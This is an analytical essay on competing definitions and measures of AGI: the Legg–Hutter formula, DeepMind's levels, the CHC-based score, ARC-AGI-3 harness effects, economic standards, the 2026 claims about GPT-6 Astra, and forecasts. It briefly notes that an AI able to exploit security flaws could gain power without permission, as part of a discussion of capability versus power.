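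A definition can limit time in the same way. Majumdar's definition includes a budget for computing power, memory, practice, time and tool use, because unlimited resources make almost any claim about what a system can do easier to meet.

The choice of tools alone can change whether a system meets the threshold. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, explains that the adapter lets the model keep its hidden reasoning between requests and store a compressed record of what it has explored. 吴 considers both results genuine, but takes the lower one as closer to the model's ability and the higher one as the ability of a complete system. The organisers do not claim that either result makes Astra AGI.

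Kapoor and Narayanan note that language models are mediocre at chess at best, but one that can search the internet and run programs can download a chess engine and beat anyone. Nobody objects when an accountant uses a spreadsheet, though it seems odd to credit the model with the engine's skill. For learning what AI can do in the world, it is better to test the complete system. Todd adds that the system has to exist. He rejects the argument that today's models are already AGI and only need better software around them, partly because the models themselves still lack some skills and partly because nobody has built that software.

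### Performance or the ability to learn

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, judges AI by how efficiently it learns, as does Joscha Bach. Chollet defines AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data. By this standard, a model that has learned a million skills from a vast amount of text may be less intelligent than a child who picks up a new game in five minutes.

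Kapoor and Narayanan describe how an agent can perform a task without retaining what it learned. A programming agent may meet a software library that appeared after its training, and work out how to use it with enough documentation and help. Unless its developers retrain it, the next user has to provide the same help again, whereas a human programmer would remember. Huxiu reports a similar weakness in Astra, which invents its own notation in unfamiliar environments and is more efficient there than the median person, but cannot carry the notation over to the next task.

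This failure to retain skills is less of an obstacle to AI research than to ordinary employment, because developers can train the next model on what the last one produced.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

All these definitions depend on a comparison with people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to do without one. IQ scores rank a person against a group, which they thought would work badly for machines, because some machines could be many orders of magnitude better than others and new technology would keep changing the group. They wanted an absolute scale, and based it on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

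Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent is π, and μ is an environment, which can be any task or game whose behaviour a computer could calculate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers all such environments. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

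In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a good agent detects this and changes its guess. A high overall score requires adapting like this in many environments, so the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards would score higher.

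An agent that acts at random is near the bottom of the scale, and AIXI is at the top. AIXI is a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward, given everything it has observed. No computer can run it exactly. People are somewhere in between, but Legg and Hutter did not know where. They thought some learning algorithms might not be far behind people, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

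If researchers could measure a person's score, they could draw a line there and call it human level, but nothing in the formula changes at that line. A slightly better agent gets slightly more reward on either side of it, and another person's score would put the line in a different place. Because the scores form a continuous range, Genewein and colleagues can discuss the path from AGI to superintelligence without saying exactly where either begins.

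The measure has serious problems. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in general, and Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

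The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this choice can reverse a ranking. For example, an environment might give the maximum reward forever after one particular first move and nothing after any other. In a language that describes this environment very briefly, it can carry 99.9% of the total weight, so an agent's first move decides almost its whole score. With a suitable language, AIXI scores close to zero, and an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter call such languages unnatural, but there is no agreed way to identify a natural one, so someone still has to decide how much each task counts, even though the formula doesn't compare agents with humans.

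### Whether "human level" is well defined

Majumdar argues that "human level" is not a well-defined property. People differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools, and there is no standard list of tasks, way of combining results or budget of resources for comparing them with a machine. Even if everyone agreed on a representative person, that person would not be general in any formal sense. People are good at tasks their surroundings and culture have prepared them for, and bad at others that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. Majumdar concludes that "human level" is a "sociological comparison" and cannot define AGI.

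The objection that humans vary shows that the phrase "human level" is incomplete, not meaningless. Researchers can test a claim of human-level performance once someone specifies the people used for comparison, the tasks and their weights, the required reliability, and the budget. Majumdar accepts this and calls unqualified claims about AGI undefined rather than false. The objection that people are not truly general matters only to someone who treats human level as proof of unlimited generality. Most definitions use it only as a threshold.

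Majumdar also proves that if a system has to reach the required average under every possible weighting of a finite set of tasks, only its lowest score matters, because one possible weighting puts all the weight on its worst task. In the worked example, the guaranteed average is 10%. This requirement is unreasonable, since no economy consists entirely of the task a machine does worst. But even a modest change in weights can change whether a system counts as AGI. If the weakest domain in the example counts for 12% of the total instead of 10%, and the other nine share the rest equally, the weighted average falls just below 100% and the system is no longer AGI.

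Majumdar also shows that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is AGI, so an AI that had to certify its own generality before improving itself would be stuck. Human-assisted improvement doesn't require this certification. AlphaEvolve, for example, only had to check whether a new program ran faster than the old one.

Human ability also changes over time. Genewein and colleagues observe that people become more capable with better technology, education and textbooks, so a threshold set at human level keeps rising. One of Todd's readers raises the same objection about expert mathematicians, who can do far more with a pencil than without one, and even more with mathematical software.

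The problem becomes severe if people may use AI. Genewein and colleagues describe an extreme case in which people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. To prevent this, they compare AGI with the median individual of today, and superintelligence with groups of experts who have only the technology of 2010. They also consider counting a system as superintelligent if it does as well alone as with help from a large group of people. They reject this partly because it might set the bar much higher, since people could still usefully help an AI that was already far better than they were.

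Fixing a date solves the technical problem but makes the comparison less relevant every year. An employer choosing between a person and an AI in 2030 will not care how well the person would have done with 2010 software.

### Whether to keep a single threshold

Toner thinks people should stop using the term AGI, which she describes as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, AI was so far from all of them that the term gave a clear enough direction. Today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others, so two people can use the term to mean completely different machines.

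Toner suggests that people who expect AI to bring a sudden change should name the development that would cause it. Her examples include fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Those who only mean that AI still has a long way to go could talk about superintelligence. That term is also vague, but it is still useful because superintelligence is further away. One of her readers replied that the term was already acquiring misleading definitions. Her argument implies that it will have the same problem as "AGI" once AI gets close to superintelligence.

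Kapoor and Narayanan object to the idea of AGI as a milestone, as well as to the word. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which had undeniably worked and had immediate effects. In their view, neither would be true of AGI. They expect the economic effects to take decades, since businesses would need years to build products, train staff and reorganise. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

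They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power. Capability belongs to the system, but power depends on what people allow it to do, so they see no level of ability at which people must lose control. The distinction is useful, but hacking makes it less clear, because an AI that can find and use security flaws may be able to increase its own power without permission. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI that found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that could let users gain unauthorized privileges.

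Their case against the milestone does not depend on economic change being slow. They accept that AI could start to improve itself rapidly and want early warning systems for this, but note that it could happen long before or long after AGI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also doubts that there will be a single AGI moment. In Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he argues that because AI is strong in some areas and weak in others, it may already have dangerous capabilities, and that scientists need to test for them. For example, an AI that is very good at designing weapons would be dangerous even if it could not organise a bathroom renovation.

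Todd gives the best reason to keep the human level as a threshold. AI with a narrower range of abilities than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, but AI that can do almost everything a person can do could act independently, more like an addition to the workforce. That might make the economy grow explosively or cause people to lose control of the AI. Todd agrees that breadth and ability are both continuous and that any line is ultimately arbitrary, but he also worries that if people call today's systems AGI, they will conclude that AGI is nothing to worry about.

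A machine can become a worker without being general, however. Most people do one job, and a translation company could replace its translators with AI that could not do a cook's job. AI can therefore change from tool to worker at different times in different occupations, and the change depends more on reliability and autonomy than on breadth.

Breadth matters because it determines whether people have other work to move to. People will do the necessary tasks that AI cannot, and those tasks will be the bottleneck. Todd is right that something important changes when AI can do nearly everything, but that happens when its lowest scores approach human level. By then, AI may already have transformed many occupations, including AI research.

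Todd would prefer more precise terms. Like Toner, he singles out the automation of AI research, which he thinks could come before AI that can do most other jobs. This milestone leaves fewer choices open, because the tasks are those of an AI laboratory and the humans used for comparison are its staff. His test is whether progress would slow more if the laboratory stopped using AI than if it dismissed all its human researchers. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply that giving up AI would slow the company by about 40% from its current pace. Dismissing every researcher would almost certainly slow it more, so Anthropic does not yet pass. A laboratory could pass while its researchers were still contributing usefully.

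## What the main scales say about the AI systems of 2026

Todd's test applies to one laboratory at a time. Most claims about AGI use a broader scale, and results for the leading systems of 2026 differ greatly among the four most common scales. GPT-6 Astra is well past the lowest level that Google DeepMind calls AGI and has mastered a well-known test of learning. It probably still falls short of OpenAI's economic definition, and its score on the fourth scale, which is based on human intelligence tests, is unknown.

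### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed the scale that Google DeepMind calls Levels of AGI. It sorts systems by performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and by generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do). A system counts as either narrow or general, and general systems have five levels:

| Level | Performance required on most cognitive tasks | General systems at this level in 2023 |
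|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging AGI | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent AGI | At least as good as the median skilled adult | None |
| 3. Expert AGI | 90th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 4. Exceptional AGI | 99th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 5. Superintelligence | Better than all humans | None |

From the Competent level upwards, assessors compare an AI only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its English writing with that of fluent, literate people. At Emerging, the level below, it only has to match an unskilled person. A system that drafts contracts slightly better than someone with no legal training, and does about as well at most other cognitive tasks, is Emerging AGI even if its contracts aren't good enough for a law firm.

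On DeepMind's scale, AGI starts well below skilled human ability. Emerging AGI overlaps with what Yudkowsky called infrahuman AI, which has broadly human abilities but is substantially inferior overall. DeepMind's researchers call such a system AGI, but it wouldn't qualify under most other definitions.

Morris and colleagues also place other people's definitions on their scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that language models were already AGI in 2023 fits the Emerging level. Legg's older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, fits Competent. OpenAI's definition fits Exceptional, three levels above Emerging. Two people can therefore agree on a system's level but disagree about whether it is AGI.

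A system's overall rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the best language models Competent at short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Their overall rating was therefore Emerging AGI.

That rating is out of date. Mathematics is now one of the leading models' strongest areas, and they are clearly better than the median skilled adult on many tasks. These models may have reached Competent AGI, but nobody can show it, because Morris and colleagues' scale still lacks the standard set of tasks that they said an unambiguous rating would need. None of the six models Epoch AI tried on its own office work met its standard for an employee, which is evidence against their having reached that level.

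An obvious criticism is that the scale has only two categories of generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes several levels of generality for AI agents. Morris and colleagues could reply that their scale already accounts for breadth, because a system must reach a level on most tasks to be rated at that level. But this rule can produce odd results. A system at the 99th percentile on 55% of tasks and at an unskilled level on the rest would be Exceptional AGI, while one that beat 60% of skilled adults at everything would be only Competent, though it might be far more useful as a general assistant. Morris and colleagues partly address this by recommending that developers publish a model's mixture of levels, which would give users more information than the overall rating.

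### DeepMind's cognitive framework

Google DeepMind's later framework drops the single rating. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

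In this procedure, researchers first test the AI on many tasks for each faculty, preferably with private questions that an outside party has checked. They then give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they calculate what percentage of these people the AI beats in each faculty, which gives a profile of the AI's strengths and weaknesses.

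On specialised work, the comparison group is easier to match than skilled adults would be. But a system has to do well in all ten faculties, so brilliant mathematics can't make up for poor social understanding.

Burnell and colleagues do not assess current AI systems, and the three profiles in their paper are of hypothetical ones. Huxiu's list of where leading models beat ordinary people and where they lag does not come from their paper. Burnell and colleagues could not have tested every faculty well, because there are large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and launched a competition to design new tests. 吴 reports that it offered $200,000 in prizes and covered five of the faculties.

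Even a complete profile would be easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true only of each faculty separately. Someone who is below average at memory may be excellent at reasoning, so most people would still have at least one faculty in which they outperform a system slightly above the median in all ten.

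It is also unclear how much a weakness in one faculty would matter in practice. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, but say researchers still need to demonstrate such links. An AI might get around a poor memory by searching its notes. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, but admit that the tools can spoil a test. If an AI looks up a historical date on the internet, the test measures its ability to search, not its memory.

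### A score based on human intelligence tests

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their test on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to go together in people. The theory divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. They specify tasks in ten domains chosen from the theory, each worth 10% of the total, and count a score of 100% as AGI.

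| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

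GPT-5's total is one point below the average Fourati calculated. Almost two thirds of the improvement over GPT-4 came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model got any points for storing long-term memories, which includes recalling the gist of a story later and continuing to apply a user's correction without being reminded.

Long-term storage is the most striking weakness, but it accounts for only 10 of the 43 points GPT-5 was missing. GPT-5 also lost seven points on speed and six each on working memory, retrieval and vision. Full marks on long-term storage would have raised its score only to 67%. A system with full marks in everything except long-term storage would score 90% and look almost finished, even though it would retain nothing it learned from one day to the next.

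The 57% score often cited in arguments about current AI belongs to a model from 2025. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Astra would very likely score higher because it is much better at solving unfamiliar problems, but how much higher is unknown. The definition describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can apply it to a newer model, but two assessors might choose different questions and get different totals.

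AI's recent achievements in mathematics can't raise the score, because GPT-5 already had all 10 of the points for mathematics. An AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10, since the definition measures AI against well-educated adults, few of whom prove famous theorems. The total could therefore stay almost the same while AI transformed a scientific field.

The main objection is that a theory of how people differ may not suit machines. People who are good at one ability in a domain tend to be good at the others, but an AI might be excellent at one and hopeless at another. The equal weights are also hard to justify, because speed, which includes reaction times and moving a mouse pointer, counts for as much as reasoning about new problems.

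Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that equal weights give priority to breadth. They also do not claim that the score measures economic value or predicts automation. This defends the score well as a comparison with people, but it implies that a laboratory's ability to automate its own research could rise sharply without the score changing much.

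### Learning unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, measures learning instead of existing knowledge. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) adds a human comparison to his definition by requiring that an AGI be able to learn every skill that people can, just as efficiently. The test consists of simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and must discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little.

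An AI gets credit for each level it completes, depending on how many moves it needs:

level score = (moves by the human baseline / moves by the AI)²

An AI that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A cap limits the reward for beating the baseline. Later levels count more, and the final score is the average over all games.

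The human baseline for each level is a typical performance among the people who completed that level, so it leaves out everyone who failed. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimate from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. An AI can therefore score well below 100% and still do better than most people who tried.

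In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest at 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra with the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter. By late November, ARC Prize's list of results showed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. The list does not include the setup used for each score.

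### Why Astra has two scores

Both setups show the model the game and pass on its moves, but they differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. That setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and short notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record of a game became too long, the setup also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

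The adapter does the same for Astra, and it had a larger effect than any other setting ARC Prize tried. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% in the standard setup at maximum effort. A model with reasoning switched off presumably has little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from better handling of the game's history.

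The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended the standard setup as the fairest way to compare models from different companies. ARC Prize had also found that custom software could be misleading. In one experiment, researchers designed software around a few of the public games, and so supplied much of the intelligence themselves. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

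That criticism does not apply to the adapter, which contains no advice about the games and uses features that OpenAI also uses in ChatGPT. The human testers also kept their train of thought from one move to the next. The adapter result is therefore better for comparing models with people, while the standard result is better for comparing models with each other. ARC Prize now publishes both, though it still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard setup.

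Many reports mixed results from the two setups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against Sol's 7.8% in the standard setup. In the standard setup alone, the score still rose eightfold in two months, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It learns the games more efficiently than people do by this measure, but at a higher cost. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they finished. The test also does not account for anything a model learned before it started to play.

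A model's training could also undermine the test. The foundation believes that developers trained models, deliberately or not, on many puzzles resembling those in its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the numbering. To make such training harder, the foundation made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 substantially different from the public ones. ARC Prize reports nothing similar for Astra, but outsiders cannot inspect its training data.

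ARC Prize said before Astra's release that mastering the games would not prove a system was AGI, and said so again when Astra mastered them. The games are small, their rules never change, and each has a definite goal. Real work often has none of these features. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, similarly says in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for something general.

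The foundation designs a harder test each time AI masters the last one, which can look like moving the goalposts. It replies that the tests are meant to find the remaining gap between AI and people, so they have to change as the gap does. That reply is reasonable if the tests are only used to rule AGI out. The models of March failed at games that ordinary people can learn in minutes, which was strong evidence that they were not AGI by Chollet's definition. When a model passes, that evidence is gone, but other gaps may remain. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, neither of which its games measure.

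### The economic standard

OpenAI's charter sets an economic standard for AGI but includes no test of it. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks of professional and computer work. For Astra, AGI Society lists scores that OpenAI reported:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Office processes | 41.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a computer's command line | 57.9% |
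| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Use of an ordinary computer | 72.6% |

吴 contrasts these results with Astra's 97.6% on very hard mathematics and concludes that Astra still often fails when a process is long or the goal is vague. The tasks are not a representative sample of jobs, so the scores do not mean that Astra can do 41% or 59% of the economy's work. The list also includes no human scores, and a benchmark designer may have chosen tasks that professionals often fail too.

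Still, the evidence suggests that Astra does not meet the charter's standard, which requires a system to be better than people at most valuable work, largely without supervision. A system that fails more than half of a set of office tasks could be better than people at them only if people also did very badly. Epoch AI's trial, which included GPT-6.2 Astra, supports the same conclusion.

Brockman considers Astra's use of computers especially important and says it can fill in forms and move through web pages at superhuman speed. It isn't necessarily as fast at whole tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* estimates that the model takes about 40 minutes for each OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 75 for Sol. Astra also fails more than a quarter of these tasks, which makes its speed less useful to an employer if someone has to find the failures.

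Rebecca Johnson, a researcher on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence at all. She told Information Age that it depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that it leaves out care, responsibility and ethical judgment. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, Morris and colleagues raise the problem that society may keep a capable system out of use.

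Researchers could avoid the second problem by testing what a system could do if people allowed it. They might give the same jobs to an AI and to professionals, then ask clients to judge the results without knowing who produced them. Johnson's objection would still apply, because the test would cover only work that people pay for. That is a serious fault if the test is meant to define intelligence, but it matters less if the test is meant to warn that many workers may soon have a cheaper competitor.

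### The claims that AGI has arrived

The dispute began well before Astra. In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argued that people who set aside confusions and human-centred bias should accept that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards".

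Chen and colleagues began with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Their main figure, given in an extract in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, is that judges in 2025 took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. They also cited gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, work with mathematicians on new proofs, and scientific hypotheses that experiments had confirmed.

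Few sceptics dispute these results. Morris and colleagues had already accepted in 2023 that language models could pass some versions of Turing's test, but they thought the test mostly showed how easy people are to fool. In a blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher objects that the comment moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they meant the same thing. The first phrase can describe anything with a broad range of abilities, but many people take the second to imply human level or more.

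After Astra's release on September 3, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and that people might later date the creation of AGI to around this model. Three days later, Huang made the much stronger claim that AGI had arrived. An era has no precise beginning, so it's hard to imagine a test result that would prove Brockman wrong.

Huang's claim is more definite, but he has not applied a consistent standard. 吴 recalls that in 2024 Huang expected AI to pass almost any exam designed for people within five years, and was willing to call that AGI. In March 2026, six months before Astra, Huang said he thought AGI had already been achieved. If so, Astra can't have brought it about. Huang also has a financial interest, because Nvidia sells the chips, and his September statement mentioned the Nvidia systems that trained Astra and the new ones about to follow. That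 interest is a good reason to ask for a test, though it does not make him wrong.

### The AGI Society's comparison and the sceptics

A week after the release, AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, including Turing's game, making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and doing ordinary jobs. It had no evidence from Astra itself for some of the tests, and it relied on earlier GPT models for Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain.

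AGI Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. An unreleased OpenAI model, stronger than Astra, found the company's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and Astra then helped to formalise and check it. Both achievements are evidence of what OpenAI can build, but only the help with formalising and checking is evidence of what Astra can do. It is easy to make the same mistake when judging the whole industry, because the most impressive results of 2026 come from several models at several companies.

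The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Huang with a specific standard he had agreed on with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, that an AI able to do at least eight of ten very different tasks would be strong evidence of generality. An earlier list by Marcus had five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing a bug-free 10,000-line program, and turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbolic form. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that it can do at least some of the last task. It can't cook without a robot body, but that wouldn't count against it on the scale by Morris and colleagues, which doesn't require physical tasks.

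Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that he could do everything it does, only more slowly. He thinks it still lacks a creative spark. Most definitions of AGI require only that AI match people, so a system could qualify without doing anything Goertzel can't. This weakens his first remark as an objection. The missing creativity still matters under these definitions, because it limits how much of his work Astra can do.

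### Facts and thresholds

Walsh said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Anyone with access to Astra can test this prediction. *Humanity's First Exam* found failures of this kind in models from several companies. Other factual questions are how often Astra completes an ordinary office job compared with the person who now does it, and whether it can retain a skill for weeks without retraining. A human comparison on AutomationBench would help answer the first, and a new score on Hendrycks and colleagues' tasks would help answer the second.

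The answers would matter more to some people in the dispute than to others. Walsh doubts that Astra matches all human cognitive capabilities, and by that standard one lasting failure would disqualify it. Agüera y Arcas would have no reason to change his mind, because he thinks language models became general when they were still bad at most things. Chen and colleagues reached their conclusion about models much weaker than Astra, so they would be unlikely to withdraw it because Astra miscounts coffee mugs. Further tests of Astra can't settle these disagreements, because they are about where the threshold should be.

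Johnson goes further and says no definition is stable enough to judge Astra by. This is a fair objection to Brockman and Huang, since neither chose a definition. But Astra can be judged by particular definitions. It is at least Emerging AGI on Morris and colleagues' scale, and the evidence suggests that it does not meet the standard in OpenAI's charter. If Brockman meant Emerging AGI, he was right, but ChatGPT had already reached that level by 2023.

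## How the definition changes the forecast date

Forecast dates for AGI depend on where the threshold is set, and they can differ greatly even when two thresholds are nearly the same. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people. The median date for a 50% chance was 2047 when the question was about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 when it was about machines that could do the same for every occupation.

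Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The researchers should therefore expect the second ability no later than the first, but they put it 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, suggests that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines. But the survey instructions were to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. A more likely explanation is that "every occupation" may bring to mind particular jobs, such as surgeon or nursery teacher, while "every task" is abstract.

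Both dates were earlier than in the 2022 survey, which gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. Someone who compared the 2022 date for tasks with the 2023 date for occupations would wrongly conclude that researchers had pushed their AGI forecast back by 56 years.

Different definitions are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues describe the survey's first milestone in one place as outperforming humans at every task, and in another as doing most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar. They also give 2050 as Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate for AGI, although they explain elsewhere that Cotra's model concerned transformative AI, which they define by how much it changes the economy and society.

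### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where people forecast the answers to questions and receive scores once the answers are known. Its two main questions about AGI each require a single system to meet four conditions:

| Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|
| Pass a text-only Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
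| Score 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to | Average 90% on exam questions in many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try |
| Explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using a robot body |

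A system has to meet every condition, so the date for each question depends on whichever condition AI meets last. For the stronger question, that could easily be the model car. An AI that could replace every office worker but was clumsy with small parts would not resolve the question, although it might well meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. A system could also meet all four conditions and still be too unreliable to hold a job.

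The Metaculus community's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. They note that a forecasting question has to name specific tests so that people can tell when to resolve it, which usually makes the target narrower and easier than AGI in the broad sense. The narrower, easier target may explain part of the 14-year gap between 2033 and the survey's 2047, and timing may explain another part, since the survey took place in 2023.

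Metaculus's good record on short-term questions is only weak evidence that its AGI forecasts are accurate. In one tournament, domain experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on ordinary forecasting questions) still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of organised discussion.

### Forecasts from 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, avoids a single date for AGI by forecasting several milestones. Todd lists five:

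- An Automated Coder can do all of an AI company's coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher can do all of its AI research and development.
- A Superintelligent AI Researcher is ahead of the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median one.
- A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An artificial superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

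The group's test for an Automated Coder is whether the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave median dates for this of January 2030 (Lifland), November 2027 (Kokotajlo) and January 2029 (Halstead). The uncertainty was much larger than the differences between these medians. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would happen by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not happen until after October 2070.

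By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a much harder milestone than an Automated Coder, would probably arrive in 2027. A system that can do all AI research can also do the coding, so Lifland's date for an Automated Coder must have moved at least two years earlier in the space of three months.

Other forecasters define their milestones differently. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave new dates on November 13 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), and the researcher Ege Erdil gave his in a debate Patel published on November 27.

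| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel, November | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
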